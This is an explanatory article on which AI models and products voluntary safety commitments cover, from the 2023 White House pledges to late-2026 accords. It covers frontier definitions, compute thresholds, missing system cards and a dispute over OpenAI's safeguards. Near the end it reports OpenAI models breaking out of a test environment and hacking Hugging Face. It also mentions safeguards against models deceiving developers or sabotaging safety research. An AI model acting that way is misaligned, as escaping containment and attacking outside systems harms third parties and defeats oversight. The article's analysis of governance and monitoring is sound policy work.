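# Which AI products safety commitments cover, and how that coverage is widened

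## What safety commitments are and what their scope means

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish some of what they find. Most of these promises cover only part of what the companies build. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI and six other companies gave the White House safety pledges. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the pledges were non-binding and applied only to future "frontier models" superior to the systems then available. They therefore did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, which the company had released that March.

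Excluding models that were already released makes some sense for pre-release testing, which can't be done after release. But the companies also promised to protect model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, and that protection would have made as much sense for GPT-4 as for its successor.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make. Its scope clause is the wording that determines which companies, models, activities or risks it applies to. A coverage gap is anything a reader might expect the promise to cover but the scope clause leaves out. In the 2023 pledges, the scope clause was a definition of "frontier model" that excluded GPT-4.

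The scope of a safety commitment may be set in the list of signatories, in a definition, or in an exception near the end. For example, sixteen companies promised public transparency at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but they kept the right to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Governments and other "trusted actors" can still expect more detailed information, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*.

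A coverage gap exists when a safety commitment doesn't apply to a model, so the company can leave that model untested without breaching the commitment. A gap doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the company may test it anyway, but outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to. Companies also sometimes fail to act on a commitment that plainly applies, and widening its scope would not fix that. For example, at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, try their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had yet to give that access, according to Computer Weekly.

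### Model, system and product

Safety documents often blur the distinction between a model, a system and a product. In the case of ChatGPT, the model is the trained network, such as GPT-4, which is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The system is that network together with OpenAI's standing instructions, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests and answers. The product is ChatGPT itself, the app that people open and pay for.

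OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without changing the product's name, or tighten a filter without changing the model. It also sells access to its models to other companies, which build their own products on them and choose many of their own safeguards. So a promise to test "models" may not cover the filters, and a promise about ChatGPT's younger users does not cover other companies' apps that use the same model.

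Most of the pledges single out frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, but each document defines the term differently. The 2023 pledges defined them as models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI.

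Lawmakers have often preferred to decide which models to cover by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's trained numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each parameter and token, roughly two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into correcting the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

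A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and some developers get more capability from the same amount. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests. This is closer to what people worry about, but no one can apply the threshold until the tests are done, and people then argue over whether the tests were good.

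Much of the detail is in documents that the companies write. A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It sets thresholds in advance (such as a model being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon) and ties measures to each. A system card, which some companies call a model card, normally comes out with a particular model and describes the developer's tests, the risks and the safeguards. Comparing the two is a good way to find gaps. If a company promises a test in its framework but the card for a new model has no result for it, the company either skipped the test, did not publish the result, or decided that the framework did not apply to that model.

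### The main instruments since 2023

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023, and *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more had joined that September. That autumn, six leading companies published their plans for assessing and reducing risk at the UK's request, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. These plans were an early form of safety framework. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies from Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and all sixteen signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. In 2025 the European Union added a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under its binding AI Act. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set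 up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the strongest models early. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on internal controls and audits. Technology companies agreed to the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026, after King Charles had brought them together in Scotland.

### Four questions about scope

Any scope clause determines which companies a commitment binds, which of their models or products it covers, at which stages of a model's life it applies (training, internal use, release, later changes), and which harms it is meant to prevent.

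The list of companies is the easiest part of a commitment's scope to check, but people still get it wrong. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although they had signed both in July 2023 and at Seoul. The Seoul signatories from outside the United States, including Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, Cohere and Zhipu.ai, did not sign either. Companies that sign the same commitments may also not all join later efforts. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, four of the seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, and Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from it. A company that builds an app on a signatory's model does not become a signatory by doing so.

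It can be harder to tell which models count, because outsiders may be unable to apply the test. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but the public has no way to do so.

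The White House was open about the order's narrow scope, writing on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute approved of the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports both reactions. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

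The same order shows why it matters which stage of release a rule refers to. Geo News, in *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), described a window of up to 30 days before public release, and CBN described it similarly. In the order itself, the window comes before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which can come much earlier than public release. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and limited it to a small group of such partners. In June it added another 150 organisations, but the public still had no access. For a model released this way, the government's window ends before the first partner gets access.

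The measures Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 each apply to a different stage. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, postponed the general release of some advanced models, and limited the internal use of one model while tests continued. It also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help build their successors.

The exclusions matter as much. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* makes clear that smaller research projects continued and that the 14-day wait is for models that advance Anthropic's capabilities. Three weeks earlier, the company had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Someone who saw only the Scripps News headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, could easily have thought the pause was wider than it was.

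Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to go further than these measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he has called for companies to assess the risks of new frontier models before they begin training them or using them internally, and for regulators to have the power to block either step.

Drafters most easily forget to cover later changes to a model. The July 2023 signatories promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had not specified whether outsiders would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that further training would change. Testing the earlier version would keep the promise, but customers would not be using quite the same model that the outsiders had tested.

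The scope of a commitment also depends on which harms it covers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord's signatories agreed to keep watch on their models, both while training them and once they are in use, for dangers "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They also agreed to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or getting access that nobody meant them to have. A lonely teenager being drawn into dependence on a chatbot does not obviously fit that list. The words "such as" keep the list open, so a signatory could choose to include that harm, but it would be hard to fault one that did not.

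A harm that one document leaves out may be covered in another. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, separately lists a community safety report, dated 30 October 2026, with new protections for teenagers. Anyone judging what OpenAI has promised about teenagers would have to read that report as well as the Accord.

The Dumfries House Principles are at the other extreme. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that they call, among other things, for AI to be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly. Almost any AI harm seems to fall within that scope. But the principles were never meant to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains, and they don't seem to require signatories to run any specific test. Companies can accept a very wide scope when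 the duties attached to it are this general, which gives anyone drafting a commitment a reason to settle the duty and the scope together.

A promise applies to a product only if the product passes on all four questions. For example, one of the July 2023 pledges was to develop ways of identifying AI-generated content. OpenAI signed it and later replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT with a stronger model. The new model is above the 2023 frontier, and ChatGPT is in public use, which is when marking AI-generated content matters. Suppose someone then uses ChatGPT to write several hundred fake local news stories.

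White House officials had written broadly of helping users to "know when content is AI generated", but the detailed statement covered only audio and visual content. The promise therefore doesn't cover the stories, which are text, though it would cover a fake photograph from the same chatbot. Ee and O'Brien, who noticed the omission, mention technical barriers to watermarking text (hiding a pattern in it that software can later detect), but could not tell whether these or political barriers had kept text out.

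## How pledges define the models they cover

Whether ChatGPT's newer models fall under the July 2023 pledges depends on the word "current". *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House document that sets out the first companies' promises, limits their scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, when the companies signed, almost every large model since then would be covered, because developers overtook GPT-4 long ago. If it means the day a model comes out, the pledges would cover only models that beat everything on the market that day, which would exclude most new models.

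The wording partly supports both readings. The definition lists the models that a new one would have to beat: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. A list of models current in 2023 suggests a threshold fixed in that year. But the names are only examples, and the companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. If the threshold stayed at its 2023 level, a pledge that lasted for years would end up covering small, cheap models that nobody thinks of as frontier.

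"Overall more powerful" is vague too. The document includes no measure of power and no designated judge, so each company decides whether its new models qualify. A model that was worse than GPT-4 at most things but much better at finding security flaws in software probably wouldn't qualify, even though hacking is one of the risks the companies promised to test for.

The scope clause also applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and some of them don't mention any. The companies promised to work towards sharing information about risks, to research bias and privacy, and to protect children, and none of these promises depends on how powerful a model is. But they are so general that it's hard to say what a company would have to do to break one.

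The promises that mention models have further limits. The red-teaming promise covers "all major public releases of new models within scope", so a company can leave out a powerful model by treating its release as minor. The watermarking promise applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermark. It also exempts content that is obviously artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

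The White House changed the threshold for the eight companies that joined in September 2023. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* cover a new model only if it is more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the promise. The change was probably made because some of the eight were well behind OpenAI. Such a company might never build a model above the industry frontier, and the July clause would then have left it with no model to test.

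A pledge that measures new models against a company's own previous best covers that company's next major advance, even if the company is far behind the leaders. The disadvantage is that the threshold differs between companies. If a model's power were a single score, a model scoring 120 would be covered at a company whose previous best scored 100 but not at one whose previous best scored 150, even though users would face much the same risks.

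Both kinds of line appeal to drafters because they contain no number that will go out of date. They also exclude everything already on the market, which probably makes companies more willing to sign.

### A worked example

Suppose a single score could measure how powerful a model is. A company signs a pledge when the best model in the industry scores 160 and the company's own best scores 150. It then releases model A (162), model B (155), model C (149) and an image generator that nobody has scored. A free app with 200 million users runs on model C.

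If the line stays where it was at signing, the July clause covers A, and the September clause covers A and B. If the line moves and the company releases A first, the company's best model then scores 162, and the September clause no longer covers B. The July clause never covered B, because B's score of 155 is below 160.

| Release | July clause, line fixed at signing | July clause, line moves | September clause, line fixed at signing | September clause, line moves |
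|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (162) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B (155) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| C (149) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Image generator | Covered if better than DALL-E 2 | Covered if better than every rival on the market | Unclear | Unclear |

With a moving line, the order of release matters. Had the company released B before A, the September clause would have covered both, because B beats 150 and A beats 155. A company that wanted to minimize testing could test its strongest model first, then release any number of slightly weaker ones without testing them.

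Coverage can also depend on competitors' releases. If a competitor released a model scoring 165 a week before A came out, the moving version of the July clause would no longer cover A, even though A had not changed. The company would have had to plan A's tests long before it could know this.

C misses the September line by one point, a difference too small to mean much on most real benchmarks. Neither clause depends on how many people use a model, so C's 200 million users don't affect whether it is covered. C could easily do more harm than A, for example by giving bad medical advice, because so many more people would act on its answers.

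It is harder to tell whether the pledges cover the image generator. The July clause uses DALL-E 2 as the standard for image generation, so it can cover an image generator if someone is willing to judge which of the two makes better pictures. The September clause sets no separate standard for image generation, so a company would have to compare its image generator with its most advanced model, which may well be a chatbot, and there is no obvious way to do that.

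### The Seoul definition

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 defined frontier AI in a footnote. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the term means very capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of the leading models.

The Seoul footnote is wider than the July 2023 wording in that it includes models that only equal the leaders. In the example, a second company that reached 160 would be in scope at Seoul but would have needed to pass 160 in July 2023. The term "general-purpose" makes the footnote narrower, because it excludes the image generator however good it is. It would also exclude a model built only to design proteins, which is awkward for a text about severe risks. The footnote has no date or list of names to show which models count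 as the leaders, so the problem with "current" remains.

Under the same footnote, every mention of models or systems in the text means only frontier ones. A signatory whose best model is far behind the leaders may therefore have no models or systems that the text covers, even though it has promised to publish a safety framework.

The Seoul text goes further than the 2023 pledges for the models it covers. Signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

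The companies choose those thresholds themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all signed, so each promised a framework that states when a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take input from their home governments where appropriate. A threshold can depend on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how the company deploys the model.

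That freedom means two companies can reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. Suppose both models could give real help to someone making a pathogen. One company's threshold depends on capability alone, so its model has crossed it. The other company's threshold depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company decides that its filters block enough dangerous requests to keep its model below the threshold. Both companies have kept the promise they made at Seoul.

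Someone comparing company frameworks should therefore look for a testing trigger as well as a threshold. The trigger determines when the company runs its tests, which might be for every new model or only for one well ahead of the last. The threshold is the test result that obliges the company to act. A strict threshold achieves little if the company rarely tests, because a model could cross it unnoticed. The framework's date also matters, since the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

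### "Frontier models" without a definition

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives the September 2026 Accord's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Accord doesn't define frontier models, so signatories have to decide which of their models count.

The Accord's wording makes its scope even less certain. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The Accord calls for controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", and each company is to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models". Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

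Taken literally, "frontier" describes the company, and the monitoring applies to all of that company's models. The imaginary company above would have to monitor C and the image generator because it also makes A. A signatory could reply that "its models" means the frontier models mentioned a few lines earlier. Both readings seem reasonable, and the companies will soon have to choose one. The White House expects them to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

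Outside auditors may not be able to correct a company's narrow reading of which models the Accord covers. Their job is to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, so they might not examine a model that the company never put under those controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method.

On the day of the signing, President Trump also ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The definition is unlikely to help much in identifying which models are at the frontier, because the phrase is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence in general (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

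The Dumfries House Principles avoid the problem by applying to all AI. They cover both building and using it, in the physical and digital worlds, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). They mention the frontier only as a place where caution is "common sense". The Principles therefore apply to C, the image generator and a robot in a warehouse as much as to A.

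The Ditchley Foundation, which organised the talks, offers the Principles as values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their own choices. LaCasse adds that it is unclear how far the Principles bind anyone.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

The executive order of June 2026 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one that reaches a set level of hacking ability on the classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the White House told the director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model after the government's window of up to 30 days.

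The order does not compare one company's model with another's. A model that reaches the threshold stays covered when a rival overtakes it, unless officials raise the threshold, and several companies can have covered models at once. But the test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking, although the 2023 signatories had promised to test for both.

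Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. A critic quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) still calls the result a "licensing regime". In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), lawyers at Skadden expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but warn that these companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

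The order left the details to a framework that officials had 60 days to design. An official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said they had finished by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

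A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy has made a little more of the US government's AI evaluation framework public. In September the government released 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

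Most of what outsiders know about the framework's scope therefore comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the August meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, meaning its developer keeps the weights private, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

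The order contains no exception for open models, so anyone who read only that public document would conclude that it covers an open model with exceptional hacking ability. But the unpublished framework apparently excludes such models.

The exclusion seems well established, since other outlets reported it from their own sources. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* relied on two people familiar with the discussions. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described the test more specifically, saying that a model's results on hacking benchmarks show whether it is state of the art. His sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that Meta and Elon Musk's company might not have to submit anything. They also expected developers and the White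 House to disagree about what "state of the art" meant.

If those accounts are right, the framework again ties coverage to a moving frontier, which the order had avoided. Suppose a model that can break into a hospital's network without help is state of the art in August. By the following spring, several rivals are better at it, and a new model with the August level of skill may no longer qualify for review. That model could still break into the hospital's network unless the hospital had improved its defences.

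There are arguments for leaving open models out. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) explains that they are thought to trail the best closed models in capability by months. The most popular open models also come from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary American review was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Testing only American open models could slow them down while their Chinese competitors carried on.

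A developer can monitor a closed model for misuse and tighten its filters after release. It can't do that with copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a check before release matters more for open models. A lag of a few months between closed and open models also means that an open model may soon have the abilities that led officials to examine a closed one.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected to a voluntary framework for closed models alone, writing that it "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of developers, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

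The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. According to the Axios account, the framework is not to be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released", which would make an extension easier because it leaves room for a test before release.

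### Compute, capability and product names

The 2023 pledges, the Seoul commitments and the June order have no compute threshold in their scope wording. To illustrate how one would work, suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the imaginary company's model A has 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a pledge with that threshold would cover A.

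B is a smaller model, with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, many of them generated by A. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation. Training B takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so B falls below the threshold, although it scores only seven points lower than A. A drafter who wanted to include B would have to count some of A's training compute towards B's total.

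Compute thresholds appeal to drafters because compute can be calculated before training and a small firm can be sure that it is exempt. However, they miss efficient and distilled models. Unlike a definition that moves with the frontier, a fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

A capability threshold would sort the same models differently. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70 on a hacking test. B scores 74 because the company trained it mainly for programming, while A scores 66. The pledge would then cover B but not A, even though A is more powerful overall. That is the right result if the concern is hacking, and it is the main reason to choose a capability threshold.

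A capability threshold works only for dangers that have a good test, and the test results come too late to influence the decision to train the model.

None of these lines would cover C. The simplest way to include it is to name it. The US government named specific models in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Forlini reported. Naming a product leaves almost no room for argument about what is covered, and it suits promises about an app that millions of people already use. But it misses anything the company later launches under another name, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

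Naming the product in a pledge is safer than naming the model inside it, because the pledge still applies when the company replaces the model. A promise about GPT-4 would have stopped covering ChatGPT when OpenAI replaced GPT-4.

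## Releases and model versions that fall outside

Companies usually decide for themselves which of their models count as frontier models, which can determine whether a model gets a safety report. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models aimed mainly at programmers, without the safety report, called a system card, that it normally publishes with new models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card.

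### Releases called "not frontier"

OpenAI had a case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. According to TechCrunch, the model beat only some of the company's existing models, and only on certain tests. OpenAI's launch post did report that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o, its older general model, 80% of the time. OpenAI published a system card for o3, a model built for harder reasoning that it released the same month.

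The July 2023 pledges called for a report on GPT-4.1 if "current" means current in 2023, because GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, but not if it means current when a model is released. OpenAI's statement is consistent with the second reading and with the Seoul definition.

A model that is behind the frontier can still be easier to misuse than the one it replaces. SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 after the release and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI sells red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems, and a threefold ratio can come from two very low rates. Still, a customer switching from the older model would want this kind of comparison, and system cards often include it.

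Some test results came out later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. The missing card therefore doesn't show that the model went untested, but developers who built on GPT-4.1 in its first weeks had no card to consult.

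OpenAI now has less discretion over which models its safety commitments cover. In May 2026 it added a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its older safety framework. The new document covers the models that California's and the European Union's AI laws define as frontier or as posing systemic risk, and those definitions rely on compute thresholds. OpenAI documents its risk assessment for each of these models in a report and publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch.

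A model like GPT-4.1 would need a report if its training compute were above the legal threshold, regardless of how a spokesperson described it. A small distilled model could still fall below the threshold. OpenAI's older framework doesn't depend on compute, so it might cover such a model, but the company decides whether it does.

### Previews and experimental releases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, plainly a frontier model, in late March 2025 without a model card. The company called it its most capable model yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That puts it in scope on either reading of the 2023 pledge, and Fortune (2025) judged that the pledge "almost certainly" covered it.

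Google said it had not yet published a card because the March version was experimental, and that it intended to publish one when the model became generally available. Companies have good reasons to release previews, since ordinary use reveals faults that a test team misses. But the public could already use this one, and labeling it "experimental" did not make it any harder to misuse.

Google first published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April. It completed the card on 28 April, 34 days after the launch, by adding a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. According to TIME, the document concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. That is reassuring, but users had no way of knowing it in the first month.

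In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to Fortune (2025), companies that signed the commitments had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. The letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It also objected that the first card lacked detail on outside evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

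According to Fortune, Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous checks by the institute and other outside testers. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and a group of outside experts that included Apollo Research and Dreadnode, which test AI systems. But Google gave the institute access only after the launch, so a bad result could no longer stop the release.

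The best defence of Google is that the Seoul text, read literally, sets no date for public reporting, so a report published a month late still counts. The 2023 pledge to publish reports on significant releases doesn't set a date either. Some people who worry a great deal about AI risk expect most of the danger to come from models that a company uses internally, long before the public sees them, so they also think the critics are focusing on the wrong problem.

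The literal defence works for Google, but it would work equally well for a company that published its card a year late. A drafter can close the gap by naming a deadline, such as the day anyone outside the company and its testers first gets access, and by stating that previews, betas and experimental versions count as releases.

Google has since had a model card ready on launch day at least once, for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, even though that model was also a preview.

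### Disputed conditions inside a framework

A company's framework can make a safeguard conditional, so the safeguard may not apply to a frontier model even if the model is fully released and described in a long system card. The best-documented dispute over such a condition concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

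GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests, which cover competition-style puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but applied the level as a precaution because it could not rule that out, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

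The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had skipped one of the safeguards required at that level. The framework requires protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group found no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before deployment.

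OpenAI answered that the safeguards were not required. In a note in the system card, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that every internally deployed model with High hacking ability needed them. It said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

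| What the model has | Safeguards due, on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards due, on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High hacking ability and long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| High hacking ability only | Yes | No |
| Long-range autonomy only | No | No |

A sensible argument supports OpenAI's reading. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour probably couldn't copy itself out of the company or sabotage months of research undetected, so safeguards against those things would prevent very little harm.

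OpenAI had weak evidence that the second condition did not apply. It admits in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

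OpenAI applied safeguards for hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out, but it didn't apply them for autonomy because it had no good test and no firm evidence. If it had used the hacking standard for both, the model would probably have needed the disputed safeguards.

One result in the card also makes it hard to be very confident that the model couldn't sustain work on long tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had early access to the model and saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. This doesn't prove the model was autonomous, because the center's specialists were working with it and may have steered it.

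OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, for five months, and thought the results suggested that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring checked the model's work only afterwards, so it couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI also concedes in the card that the monitoring would not have been adequate for the report on internal deployment risks that the framework requires. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI seems, by its own account, to have fallen short of that requirement.

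Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Instead, OpenAI published its narrower reading in the card for the first model that this reading exempted.

The dispute also matters legally, because a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

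Five months later, in July 2026, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows how quickly a condition can go from seeming remote to being met, which is a problem if nobody has a good test for it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

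The incident also set off an argument about another condition. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Several experts thought the July models had reached that level. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but he accepted that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because a model might have to show that it could exploit the most severe flaws as well. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the level and promised a technical report.

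Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its practice has meanwhile moved beyond the disputed wording. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, by the end of October OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Codex, along with every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends this monitoring to every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

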